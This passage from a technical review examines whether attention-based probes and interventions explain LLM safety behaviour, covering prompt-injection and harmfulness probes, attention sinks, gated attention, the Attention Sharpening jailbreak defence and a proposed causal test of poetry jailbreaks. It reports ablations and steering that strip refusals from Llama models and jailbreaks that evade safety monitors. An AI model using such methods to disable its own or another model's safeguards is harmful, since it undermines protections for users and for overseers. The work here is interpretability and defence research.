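Here $w_j$ is the weight of feature j when the probe is trained on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight when dataset i is left out. A value near 1 means that the feature matters whichever dataset is left out. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 fell to half their weight or less, and one kept only 3% of its weight when jayavibhav was left out.

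Removing those 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features compensated, so Fomin doesn't claim that the features cause the drop. He also removed the 16 directions in the hidden states that best identified the dataset. This raised accuracy by 21 points on LLMail-Inject but lowered it by 34 points on InjecAgent, and overall accuracy fell slightly. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, which makes it hard to remove one and keep the other.

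Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop. A new dataset may contain attacks that really differ from those in training. The 0.912 AUROC also combines scores from 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. This can lower the AUROC even if each probe ranks its own prompts well.

The variety of the training data makes a large difference. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful dataset and one harmless one. With Llama-3.1-8B, their probes detected only 15% or 42% of the requests in AdvBench, a dataset of harmful requests, depending on the harmful dataset used for training. Fomin's probe detected 91% with the same model, also without training on AdvBench. On new data, some of Wang and colleagues' probes flagged harmless requests more often than harmful ones. One trained on Gemma-3-27B flagged about 10% of the harmless requests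 in an unseen dataset and none of the harmful requests in HarmBench. A badly placed threshold can't explain this, since no threshold should flag a larger share of harmless requests than harmful ones.

The choice of classifier also affects how well a probe transfers. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) tested hidden-state probes on nine models and seven safety benchmarks, leaving out one benchmark at a time. Logistic regression gave sharper boundaries on the training benchmarks, but comparing a prompt with the average of each class was more reliable on the hardest unseen ones. Similarly, in the prompt-injection result, a classifier that ignored correlations between heads transferred better than one that used them.

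Testing a probe on a held-out dataset exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on that dataset. For the poetry study, researchers could train the format probe on DeepSeek-R1's poems and test it on poems by people. If the human poems were also much longer than the prose, the probe could still pass by detecting length, so the test would need length-matched prose as well.

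## Does a high attention weight mean the model uses that token?

Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether a token with a high attention weight has a large effect on the output. A probe on attention maps can work even if it doesn't, as long as the weights correlate with the label. In the poetry study, attention to the harmful request was the best predictor of whether Qwen3-14B would answer safely. Concluding that those words drive the decision would assume that high-weight tokens have a large effect.

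### Attention is not explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this assumption on small text classifiers. In their main set-up, a recurrent network reads the text word by word in both directions and produces a hidden state $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, and the weighted sum of the hidden states determines the prediction. For a yes-or-no label this is

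$$\hat y=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

where θ is a learned vector. They trained such models to classify film reviews, news articles, tweets and hospital records, to answer questions about short texts, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

They compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in the word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The other was the change in the prediction after deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means the two measures agree on 70% of pairs.

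Average agreement (τ) between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. They acknowledge that many irrelevant words could add noise and lower τ. But the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and deletion, which was on average more than 0.2 higher than that between attention and deletion.

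In a second set of experiments, they changed only the attention weights of trained models. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the prediction, even when one word had received most of the attention. They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the original attention was concentrated on the word "waste" and the altered attention on "was". The model's score for the review being positive was 0.01 in both cases.

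Different attention weights can give nearly the same prediction because the prediction depends only on the weighted average of the words' scores, $\theta\cdot h_t$. If the recurrent network has already spread the evidence for the prediction across the words' hidden states, the scores might be −4.4, −4.6 and −4.8. Any set of weights then gives a prediction between 0.008 and 0.012. Jain and Wallace suspected this kind of mixing. The records of patients with diabetes were an exception, because changing the attention did change the predictions. Jain and Wallace think a few words in these records reveal the diagnosis.

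### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the conclusion drawn from the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. An average film review in the data has 179 words, so a great many weightings can produce the same single output number. Finding a second explanation also doesn't prove the first one false.

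Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on the yes-or-no classification tasks. The first gave every word the same weight. This lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01 on two news datasets, so they dropped both because attention hardly mattered for them. The second compared eight models that differed only in their random seed. For patients without diabetes, attention varied widely across these models, so Jain and Wallace's altered weights are less remarkable for this group.

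The third test put the learned weights into a simpler model that processes each word on its own. For the fourth, they trained an adversary, a complete model whose predictions had to match the original's while its attention differed. Training minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where a is the adversary and b the original model. TVD measures the difference between their predictions, KL measures the difference between their attention weights, and λ sets how much the second counts. The table gives F1 scores:

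| Dataset | Recurrent model, learned weights | Recurrent model, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, recurrent model's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Short review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

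The adversary's results support both sides. On film reviews its F1 was 0.905, as good as the original's, although the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their attention weights was 0.615, out of a maximum of 0.69. So a trained model can make the same predictions with very different attention. But in the simple model, the adversary's weights did worse than equal weights, while the original's did better. The original weights evidently pick out words that are informative on their own. The adversary probably succeeds because its recurrent network moves information to whichever words it attends to, which doesn't help a model that processes each word separately.

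Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that the answer depends on whether an explanation must be faithful to the model's computation or only plausible to a reader. They concede that their adversarial models, which make similar predictions with different attention weights, should worry anyone who wants attention to provide the one faithful explanation. Designers of a safety monitor would want a faithful explanation, because a plausible explanation of a refusal doesn't help them predict when the refusal will fail.

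How easily attention can be manipulated also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train similar adversaries for question answering and sentence inference but couldn't get them to produce different attention. The training method may have failed, but the result fits the idea that attention is easiest to manipulate when the output is a single yes or no.

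### What carries over to transformers

Neither study's numbers apply directly to a language model. In the recurrent classifiers, everything that reaches the prediction passes through one attention layer. In a transformer, the residual stream also carries each token's vector past the attention heads, and other heads may supply the same information. Changing one head's attention weights could therefore leave the answer unchanged even if that head normally contributes to it.

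The two underlying problems do carry over. The effect of an attention weight depends on the vector it multiplies, and the vector at a word's position may contain information from other words. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies, because an artificial attention map is weak evidence about a language model that would never produce it.

### Weights and value vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote a head's output as a sum with one term per token:

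$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is token j's value vector multiplied by the matrix that mixes the heads' outputs, and each term has length $\alpha_{ij}\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 gives a term of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 5 gives a term of length 1.0. The second token therefore contributes over twelve times as much to the sum, even though it has a quarter of the attention weight.

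They measured attention weight and vector length in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. The lengths typically varied by about 22% around a head's average, but in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. For the separator token, which gets much of BERT's attention, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Common words also tended to have shorter vectors, although they didn't get systematically lower weights.

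Kobayashi and colleagues used a translation model's attention to guess which German word each English word came from, then compared the guesses with reference alignments. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with raw weights and 25.0% with the weighted lengths. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 60.4%, respectively. Including the vectors reduced errors, but with either method, attention in most layers was a poor guide to which words matched.

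The correction can reverse the interpretation of an attention feature. Take the last row of the small map from earlier, (0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2), where the first two tokens are the context and the other two are the answer. Its lookback ratio is 0.60. If the vector for the first token, the start marker, has length 0.1 and the others have length 1, the weighted row is (0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2) and the ratio falls to 0.27. The raw ratio suggests that the head draws mostly on the context, but most of what it adds comes from the answer.

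*Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) builds this correction into its features by multiplying each column of the map by the length of that token's vector. The 72 features from the poetry study use raw weights. If Qwen3-14B resembles BERT in this respect, raw weights are especially misleading for punctuation and function words, whose features had the largest coefficients for telling verse from prose.

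Length is still an incomplete measure because it ignores direction. If a head gives an attention weight of 0.5 to each of two tokens with the vectors (2, 0) and (−2, 0), each token contributes a vector of length 1, but the contributions cancel and the head's output is zero.

### A position holds more than its word

At the first layer, the vector at a word's position describes little besides that word. Each attention layer then adds information from earlier positions, so attention to a position in later layers isn't the same as attention to its word.

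Suppose a prompt asks for a bread recipe. In layer 1, the attention weight from the full stop to "bread" is 0.7. In layer 2, the weight from the last token is 0.8 to the full stop and 0.02 to "bread". If all value vectors have similar lengths, the influence of "bread" on the last token is about 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 through the full stop and 0.02 directly. The layer 2 head is therefore mostly collecting information about bread, although its map shows attention to punctuation.

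A real model has many more such routes. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, derive an upper limit on how strongly token i can affect token j after L layers:

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert\le C^L\sum_{\text{paths }i\to j}\bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\,\bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

The left side measures how much token j's final hidden state changes when token i's initial vector changes slightly. C limits how much a layer can amplify a change, and each $\bar\alpha$ adds up the weights of all heads plus a term for the residual stream. The sum runs over every chain of positions from i to j, so a weight in a single map is one factor in some of the sum's terms. The formula also assumes fixed weights, but changing a word would change them too.

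This affects every feature that assigns attention to regions or roles. For example, Attention Tracker's focus score leaves out the template tokens after an email. By the later layers, those tokens may contain information about an injection in the email, and the last token can get that information from them without attending to the email.

The first token is an exception because, in a model that reads from left to right, it can attend only to itself. Its hidden state is therefore the same in every prompt that starts with it, so a head that attends to the start marker can't get information about the rest of the prompt from it.

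### What attention sinks do

The start marker often gets most of the attention. Barbero and colleagues found that it received almost 80% in a typical prompt for the largest Llama 3.1 model (405B). A common explanation, which *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises, is that softmax weights have to sum to 1 even when no token is relevant, so the surplus goes to an early token that every later token can see.

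Surplus attention does little harm if the sink's value vector is short. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's values are much smaller than those of other tokens. Its keys are also small, but they attract attention because they point in nearly the same direction as the queries.

Barbero and colleagues show that one head in Google's Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the start marker, which has the shortest value vector, so a high weight on the marker means the head is adding almost nothing to the residual stream.

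Barbero and colleagues argue that idle heads are useful because they slow the mixing between positions. They changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread to other tokens' hidden states. The change spread much further when they removed the start marker. If a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the marker, removing the marker makes the other weights five times larger, unless another token becomes the sink. Removing a token that contributes almost nothing can therefore still harm a model. According to *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), the harm can be substantial, even though many of the heads that specialise in sinks are redundant.

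A head that attends mostly to a sink is not always idle. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs et al., 2026) describes two kinds of sink in image models that look the same in an attention map. The first kind has very short value vectors, less than a fifth of the usual length in the model the paper examines most closely. The second kind has value vectors of normal length and adds nearly the same vector to every position. Setting a sink's value vector to zero hardly changed the model's final hidden states for the first kind but changed them substantially for the second. For the second kind, replacing the value vector with one from a sink in another image had a much smaller effect than setting it to zero, so these sinks seem to pass on mostly the same content whatever the image.

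These experiments don't show how common the second kind is in language models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that no single mechanism produces sinks in all architectures, so results for one model may not hold for another.

A feature built on sinks can still predict an outcome, because which heads are idle depends on the text. In the apostrophe example, the head's attention to the start marker falls whenever an apostrophe appears. The start marker's sink score measures how idle the head is, not how much the model uses the marker. Sinks later in the text can carry information about the prompt or the answer, which may be why the probe by Binkowski and colleagues seemed to rely on sinks with large value vectors.

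Idle heads are a bigger problem for the features of Sorokoletova and colleagues, which keep only the strongest head in each layer. For a token that acts as a sink, that head will often be idle.

### Models without sinks

If sinks exist because a head has no other way to do nothing, giving it one should make them disappear. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, from Alibaba's Qwen team and several universities, did this with a learned gate on each head's output:

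$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW_\theta)$$

Y is the head's output, X is the hidden state of the attending token, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. A gate value near 0 switches the output off. Averaged across layers, the first token received 46.7% of the attention in a standard model and 4.8% in a gated one. In layer 21, its share was 83% without the gate and 4% with it.

This is good evidence for the idle-head explanation. The gated models also performed better. A 15-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 58.8 to 60.8. But the gate adds flexibility in other ways, so we can't attribute the improvement to the missing sinks alone.

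*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* describes another proposal, which is to add a constant to the softmax denominator. If three tokens each have a score of −3, ordinary softmax gives each one a weight of 0.33. With a constant of 1, each gets 0.05/(1 + 0.15) ≈ 0.04, and the row sums to 0.13. The sum then shows how active the head is.

A map without sinks is easier to look at but not necessarily easier to interpret. Suppose a gated head gives 0.6 to the word "poison", whose vector has length 2. The contribution is 1.2 if the gate is fully open and 0.024 if its value is 0.02, and the attention map is the same in both cases. Features for such a model should include the gate. If a head has a single gate value $g_i$ for each token, the size of a contribution is

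$$g_i\,\alpha_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$$

Gating may also remove only one kind of sink. In the image models, Fesser and colleagues found that gating reduced the number of idle sinks per image from 0.25 to zero but raised the number of sinks that add a shared vector from 0.09 to 3.80.

Probes built on attention sinks will need retesting on gated models. The four models in the 2026 study by Binkowski and colleagues all date from 2024 and use ordinary softmax attention. In a gated model, much of the information about which heads are idle would move from the attention maps to the gates, so a probe on each head's average gate value might be a better replacement than new sink scores.

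## What would show that an attention pattern causes the outcome?

To show that an attention pattern causes a refusal, researchers have to change the pattern and check whether the refusal changes too. A probe can't show this because it only observes the model. A successful probe supports the claim that a label is decodable, meaning that some part of the model contains enough information to predict it. A stronger claim is that the model uses this part, meaning that later layers depend on it when processing ordinary prompts. A third claim is that changing the part changes the model's behaviour.

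Any of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose a model refuses when the signals from its attention heads add up to more than 1. On a harmful prompt, heads A, B and C each add 0.6, for a total of 1.8. Harmfulness can be decoded perfectly from head D's output, but no later layer uses that output. Removing A leaves 1.2, so the model still refuses, even though it was using A. Removing both A and B leaves 0.6, and the model answers. Head E adds nothing on ordinary prompts, so the model doesn't use it there, but if a researcher forces it to add −1, the total falls from 1.8 to 0.8 and the model answers.

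### Harmfulness is decodable almost everywhere

Linear probes succeed on so many attention heads that their accuracy can't show which heads affect the outcome. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used 420 harmful and 420 harmless instructions to train a probe on the output of each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B-chat. About half of the probes were over 95% accurate on held-out instructions, and the worst was 78% accurate. The harmful and harmless instructions came from different datasets, so the probes may partly have detected differences in wording.

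They then removed the heads with the most accurate probes, between 10 and 300 at a time. But chance must have decided much of the order among the roughly 500 heads whose probes had over 95% accuracy. The held-out set had 240 instructions, so each of these probes made between 0 and 11 errors, which allows only 12 different scores.

Wei and colleagues also estimated how much each weight in the model mattered for refusing harmful requests and for following ordinary instructions, then removed the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. At any given level of general ability, this made the model answer more harmful requests than removing the probe-ranked heads did. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because removing single weights is more precise than removing whole heads. It still supports their conclusion that the most predictive heads aren't necessarily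 the only ones responsible for refusals.

Training probes on fewer examples can help narrow the search for heads that affect refusals, but the evidence that they do comes from zeroing them. *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) probed the heads of models that take both images and text. With 10% of a safety dataset for training, probes on over half of the heads were more than 80% accurate. With 0.1%, far fewer were. Zeroing the 32 best heads from the 0.1% test cut refusals of harmful prompts by 15% and hardly changed the score on a general test. Zeroing the 32 best heads from the 10% test did more harm to general ability. The 0.1% test may have found more specialised heads because a probe can learn from a few examples only if the two classes are far apart in the head's output.

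### How the interventions work

Researchers can intervene on a head's output, its attention map or both. The last row of the small map from earlier, (0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2), gives the attention from token 4 to tokens 1 to 4.

Zeroing a head replaces its output with a vector of zeros, so the head adds nothing to the residual stream. If the head normally adds about the same vector on every prompt, removing it gives all later layers unusual input. Some researchers therefore substitute the head's average output.

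Flattening changes the attention map but keeps the value vectors. The researcher multiplies the head's query matrix by a tiny number, which brings all scores close to 0, so softmax gives every visible token the same weight. With four visible tokens, the row becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

Blocking cuts the connection between chosen tokens. To stop token 4 from attending to token 2, the researcher sets the attention score between them to minus infinity before the softmax. The softmax then distributes the missing weight among the other tokens in proportion to their original weights, so token 4's row becomes (0.56, 0, 0.22, 0.22). This blocks only the direct route, and information from token 2 may still reach token 4 through token 3. To block the indirect routes as well, the researcher has to stop all later tokens from attending to token 2 in every layer.

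Rescaling is a milder version of blocking. The researcher multiplies the weights on a chosen group of tokens by a constant c and rescales the row so that it sums to 1 again, which is the same as adding ln c to the group's scores. If the group's share of the attention was p, its new share is

$$q=\frac{cp}{cp+1-p}$$

Tripling the weight on token 2 raises its share from 0.1 to 0.3/1.2 = 0.25.

Copying activations takes two prompts, for example one that the model refuses and one that it answers. The researcher runs the refused prompt and saves a head's output at some token, then runs the answered prompt and inserts the saved output at the corresponding token. Let m be a measure of the tendency to refuse, such as the log-odds that the answer opens with a refusal. The share of the difference that the copy restores is

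$$r=\frac{m_{\text{copied}}-m_{\text{answered}}}{m_{\text{refused}}-m_{\text{answered}}}$$

If m is 3 for the refused prompt, −1 for the answered one and 1 after copying, the copy restores half of the difference. The inserted vector comes from a real run, so later layers are more likely to receive the kind of input they normally process. The method needs matching tokens in the two prompts, which is a problem when the prompts differ in length.

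### Removing a head or flattening its attention

*On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* compared flattening with scaling a head's output down to almost nothing, which has nearly the same effect as zeroing. To choose heads in Llama-2-7B-chat, the researchers collected the final layer's hidden states for a set of harmful requests, computed the main directions in which they varied, and disabled one head at a time. They picked the head whose loss rotated these directions most, and then repeated the search with that head already disabled. The table shows how much the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose, in percentage points, on two test sets (Malicious Instruct, then JailbreakBench):

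| Ablation | 1 head | 3 heads | 5 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened attention | 63, 58 | 72, 68 | 66, 63 |
| Scaled-down output | 1, −1 | 2, −1 | 3, 0 |

Flattening provides some of the most direct evidence that attention patterns matter for safety, because it leaves the value vectors unchanged. The researchers also flattened each of the model's 1,024 heads separately. Flattening most of them had a negligible effect, so the procedure isn't disruptive in itself. Scores on general tasks fell only a little. The researchers conclude that the heads that affect safety do so by extracting crucial information from the prompt.

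Another possible explanation for the gap between the two rows is that the head is idle on harmful prompts. Suppose it gives 90% of its attention to the start marker, whose value vector has length 0.1, and spreads the rest over 99 tokens with value vectors of length 1, all pointing the same way. Its output has length 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19, so removing it changes little. Flattening gives every token a weight of 0.01 and raises the length to 0.99. The head then adds a large vector that later layers don't normally get from it on such prompts, which could disturb the refusal. In this case the model would depend on the head's output staying small, not on any information the head extracts. Checking whether the important heads attend mostly to a sink on harmful prompts would help decide between the two explanations.

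In another test, the researchers chose a different head for each request, the one that most changed the model's next-word prediction when disabled. Flattening that head raised the share of requests answered from 4% to 64% on average. This is weaker evidence than the results in the table, where the same few heads were disabled for all requests, because choosing a head for each request can pick out accidental effects. If flattening a head had a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping a given refusal by accident, at least one of the 1,024 heads would flip it for about 64% of requests. The selection rule wouldn't find every such head, but it does favor heads that disrupt the model's output when disabled.

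The researchers also built a hybrid model that took its attention weights from the base version of Llama 2 (before safety training) and everything else from the chat version. It was almost as safe as the chat version, so safety training probably didn't have to change the attention heads much. Later components may have learned to use information the heads already provided.

### Pushing a model towards or away from refusal

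Yin and colleagues found heads in two Llama models that push towards refusal on plain harmful requests but much less on jailbreaks. To test whether these heads affect refusal, they subtracted a vector from each head's output at the end of the prompt, without changing the attention maps. The vector was 0.8 times the direction in which that head's output favours refusal. In Llama-3-8B, doing this to 21 selected heads made the model answer 99.5% of the harmful requests it normally refused, compared with 4.0% for 21 random heads. In Llama-2-7B, the figures were 83.7% for 20 selected heads and 10.2% for 20 random ones.

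The random heads make this a much better test than an ablation without a comparison. But the published algorithm doesn't rescale the vectors to a common length, so the push may have been larger in the selected heads. A stricter control would use a push of the same size in the random heads. Subtracting a vector can also change behaviour through a route that a real jailbreak doesn't use, as with head E in the example. Sample answers remained coherent and on topic, but Yin and colleagues leave a full set of capability tests to future work.

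They also traced where the weaker push during jailbreaks came from, by multiplying the attention weight on each token by how far the token's value vector pushes towards refusal. The words of the harmful request contributed about as much in the weakened heads as in the robust heads, which kept pushing towards refusal during jailbreaks. The difference came from the text around the request, which contributed about −1.5 standard deviations in the weakened heads and about +1.5 in the robust heads. A feature that only measures attention to the request would miss this difference.

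An intervention can also make a model refuse more. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal from the hidden states of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In poorly aligned models, the probe's score stayed high while the model was thinking about a harmful request, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. They passed each head's output at that point through the probe separately and found a small set of heads that lowered the score. Scaling down about 3% of heads brought the share of harmful answers below 10%.

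Random damage is unlikely to restore such a specific behaviour. But a model that refuses everything or writes gibberish would also give few harmful answers, so the model also needs to be tested on harmless requests.

### When an ablation has no effect

Removing a head that the model uses may change nothing, because other components supply the same signal. In the example with heads A, B and C, if any one is removed, the other two still trigger a refusal. Later heads can also contribute more once an earlier head is removed. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026) ranked heads by their attention to the system prompt and found that removing the top 20 changed at most one refusal per model, although disturbing attention in the same layers did change behaviour.

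A null result can also come from a crude measure. If an ablation lowers the probability of refusing from 0.99 to 0.70, a model that always outputs the most probable token will still refuse. The change would show up in the log-odds of refusing, which would fall from 4.6 to 0.8. A small sample can also hide an effect. If none of 50 refusals changes, the ablation could still change as many as about 6% of refusals in general.

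Researchers can make a null result more convincing by removing heads in groups and by showing that the test detects an effect where one is expected. For example, if removing 20 candidate heads changes nothing but removing 20 heads identified in an earlier safety study makes the model answer, the test can detect an effect.

### When an ablation causes general damage

An ablation may stop a model from refusing only because it damages the model's general abilities. Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for refusals without sparing those needed for ordinary instructions. The model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six general tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Three of these tests offer two choices and three typically offer four, so guessing would average about 0.375. A model that can no longer answer simple questions probably can't write a proper refusal either.

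Their more selective method removed less than 3% of the weights. One version made the model answer 92% of harmful requests, while accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.51, a loss of about a third of its original margin above guessing. This is good evidence that refusal is easier to destroy than general ability, although the two aren't fully separate.

Damage to a model can look like a loss of safety, depending on how researchers score its answers. Wei and colleagues counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack, so gibberish counted as unsafe. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* counted nonsense as a failed attack, which is partly why its measured effect shrank when the researchers disabled more than about three heads. Sorting answers into refusals, harmful answers, and irrelevant or incoherent ones avoids confusing damage with a change in safety.

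Zeroing random heads is an essential control, but it can do more damage than zeroing the selected ones. When Zheng and colleagues zeroed 32 random heads, the model began to give completely irrelevant answers. Zeroing their selected heads harmed general ability far less, which suggests that the drop in refusals was specific. But when they zeroed 64 selected heads, general ability fell sharply too. An intervention therefore needs testing at several strengths, with general ability measured at each.

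### Attention Sharpening

If jailbreaks work by drawing attention away from the harmful request, restoring that attention should defend against them. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) measured how much attention the last token of the prompt gave to a harmful request, relative to the same request on its own. As an automated attack revised the text added to the request, the median across heads in Gemma2-9B fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3. The added text stayed the same length, so dilution by a longer prompt can't explain the fall.

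Their defence, Attention Sharpening, divides the attention scores for prompt tokens by a temperature T below 1. It keeps the total attention to the prompt, S, and gives more of it to the tokens that already have the most:

$$\alpha'_i=S\,\frac{\alpha_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j\alpha_j^{1/T}}$$

With the defence, the average success rate of jailbreaks fell from 100% to 51% across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The rate fell to 28% for Gemma2-9B and 75% for Mistral-7B. The defence needs no extra computing time and reduces answer quality only slightly. GPT-4 chose the defended models' answers over those of an older OpenAI model 80.7% of the time, compared with 83.2% without the defence.

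The result is useful as a defence but weak as a causal test, because sharpening doesn't necessarily restore attention to the request. Suppose a head gives 0.5 to the start marker, 0.3 to a word in the surrounding text and 0.2 to a word in the harmful request. Sharpening with T = 0.5 changes these weights to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, so attention to the request falls by almost half. Hu and colleagues accept that the defence could work in two ways. Attention may concentrate on the request and trigger a refusal, or on the surrounding text, so that the model misses the request and writes something harmless. A third possibility, as in the example, is that more attention goes to the start marker, which acts as a sink, and some heads become idle.

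The starting success rate was 100% because the test used only jailbreaks that had already succeeded. Any disturbance could make some of them fail, even one unrelated to the harmful request. To show that attention to the request matters, researchers would have to rescale the attention weights on the request directly and compare the effect with that of an equally large change to the weights on other tokens.

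### A test of the poetry finding

The same approach could test whether attention explains why poems get past refusals. The poetry study found only a correlation between attention to the harmful request and the safety of Qwen3-14B's answers. One causal hypothesis is that verse makes the model answer by reducing its attention to the request.

The existing data would supply enough prompts, since the study's counts imply at least 435 pairs in which the poem got an unsafe answer and the prose got a safe one. The researchers should keep only pairs in which the model clearly refused the prose, because "safe" also covers vague replies. They should mark the words that express the request before looking at any attention data, then choose heads using half of the pairs and test them on the other half.

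Each pair also needs a prose version that matches the poem's length and keeps as much of its vocabulary as possible. If the model also answers this version, the verse form isn't needed to explain the unsafe answer. The most informative cases are those where the model refuses this version but answers the poem.

For these cases, the researchers would measure how much attention each head gives to the request at the end of the prompt, weighting it by the length of the value vectors so that idle heads don't dominate. They would select the heads in which this attention differs most between the poem and the long prose. Then they would run the poem again and rescale the attention in these heads until the request gets the same share as in the prose. To move a share from p to q, the weights need multiplying by

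$$c=\frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-q)}$$

If the request gets 12% of a head's attention in the prose and 4% in the poem, c is about 3.3. The rescaling should begin at the template tokens after the prompt, before the model starts to refuse or comply.

The hypothesis predicts that the model will now refuse more of the poems. It also predicts the reverse, so lowering the attention in the long prose to the poem's level should make the model answer more of those requests. Rescaling a quarter, half and all of the way would show whether the effect grows with the size of the change. These controls would help to rule out other explanations:

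| Control | Result that would count against the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Rescale function words that start with the same share of attention | Refusals of the poems rise just as much, so any disturbance works |
| Rescale the request in random heads from the same layers | Refusals rise just as much, so the selected heads aren't special |
| Rescale the main request in harmless poems | The model refuses these too, so the change makes it refuse in general |
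| Test general ability with the rescaling in place | Scores fall sharply, so the change damages the model |

Judges who don't know which intervention produced an answer should sort the answers into refusals, harmful answers and irrelevant or incoherent ones. If rescaling attention to the request restored 30% of refusals across 200 test pairs, and rescaling attention to function words restored 10%, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

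To test whether the attention weights or the content matters, the researchers would copy the selected heads' outputs from the prose run into the poem run. They would do this at the template tokens after the prompt, which are identical in both runs, so their positions correspond even though the prompts differ. If copying restores refusals but rescaling doesn't, the cause is more likely to be in the value vectors than in how much attention the request gets. This could happen if the surrounding verse pushes against refusal, as the text around the request did in the Llama jailbreaks. Copying from a harmless prose request should not restore refusals.

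If neither method works, the researchers should copy the complete hidden states of the template tokens, one layer at a time, which transfers much more than the output of a few heads. If this restores refusals, the experiment can detect an effect, and the selected heads are probably not the main cause. If it also fails, the answer may depend on tokens that attend directly to the poem, and the next test would be to block that attention.

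A positive result would apply only to one model and to poems written by another model. Qwen3-32B would be a good second test because poems raised its rate of unsafe answers even more. If attention to the request is the cause, the same rescaling should also restore refusals in Qwen3-32B and for poems written by people.
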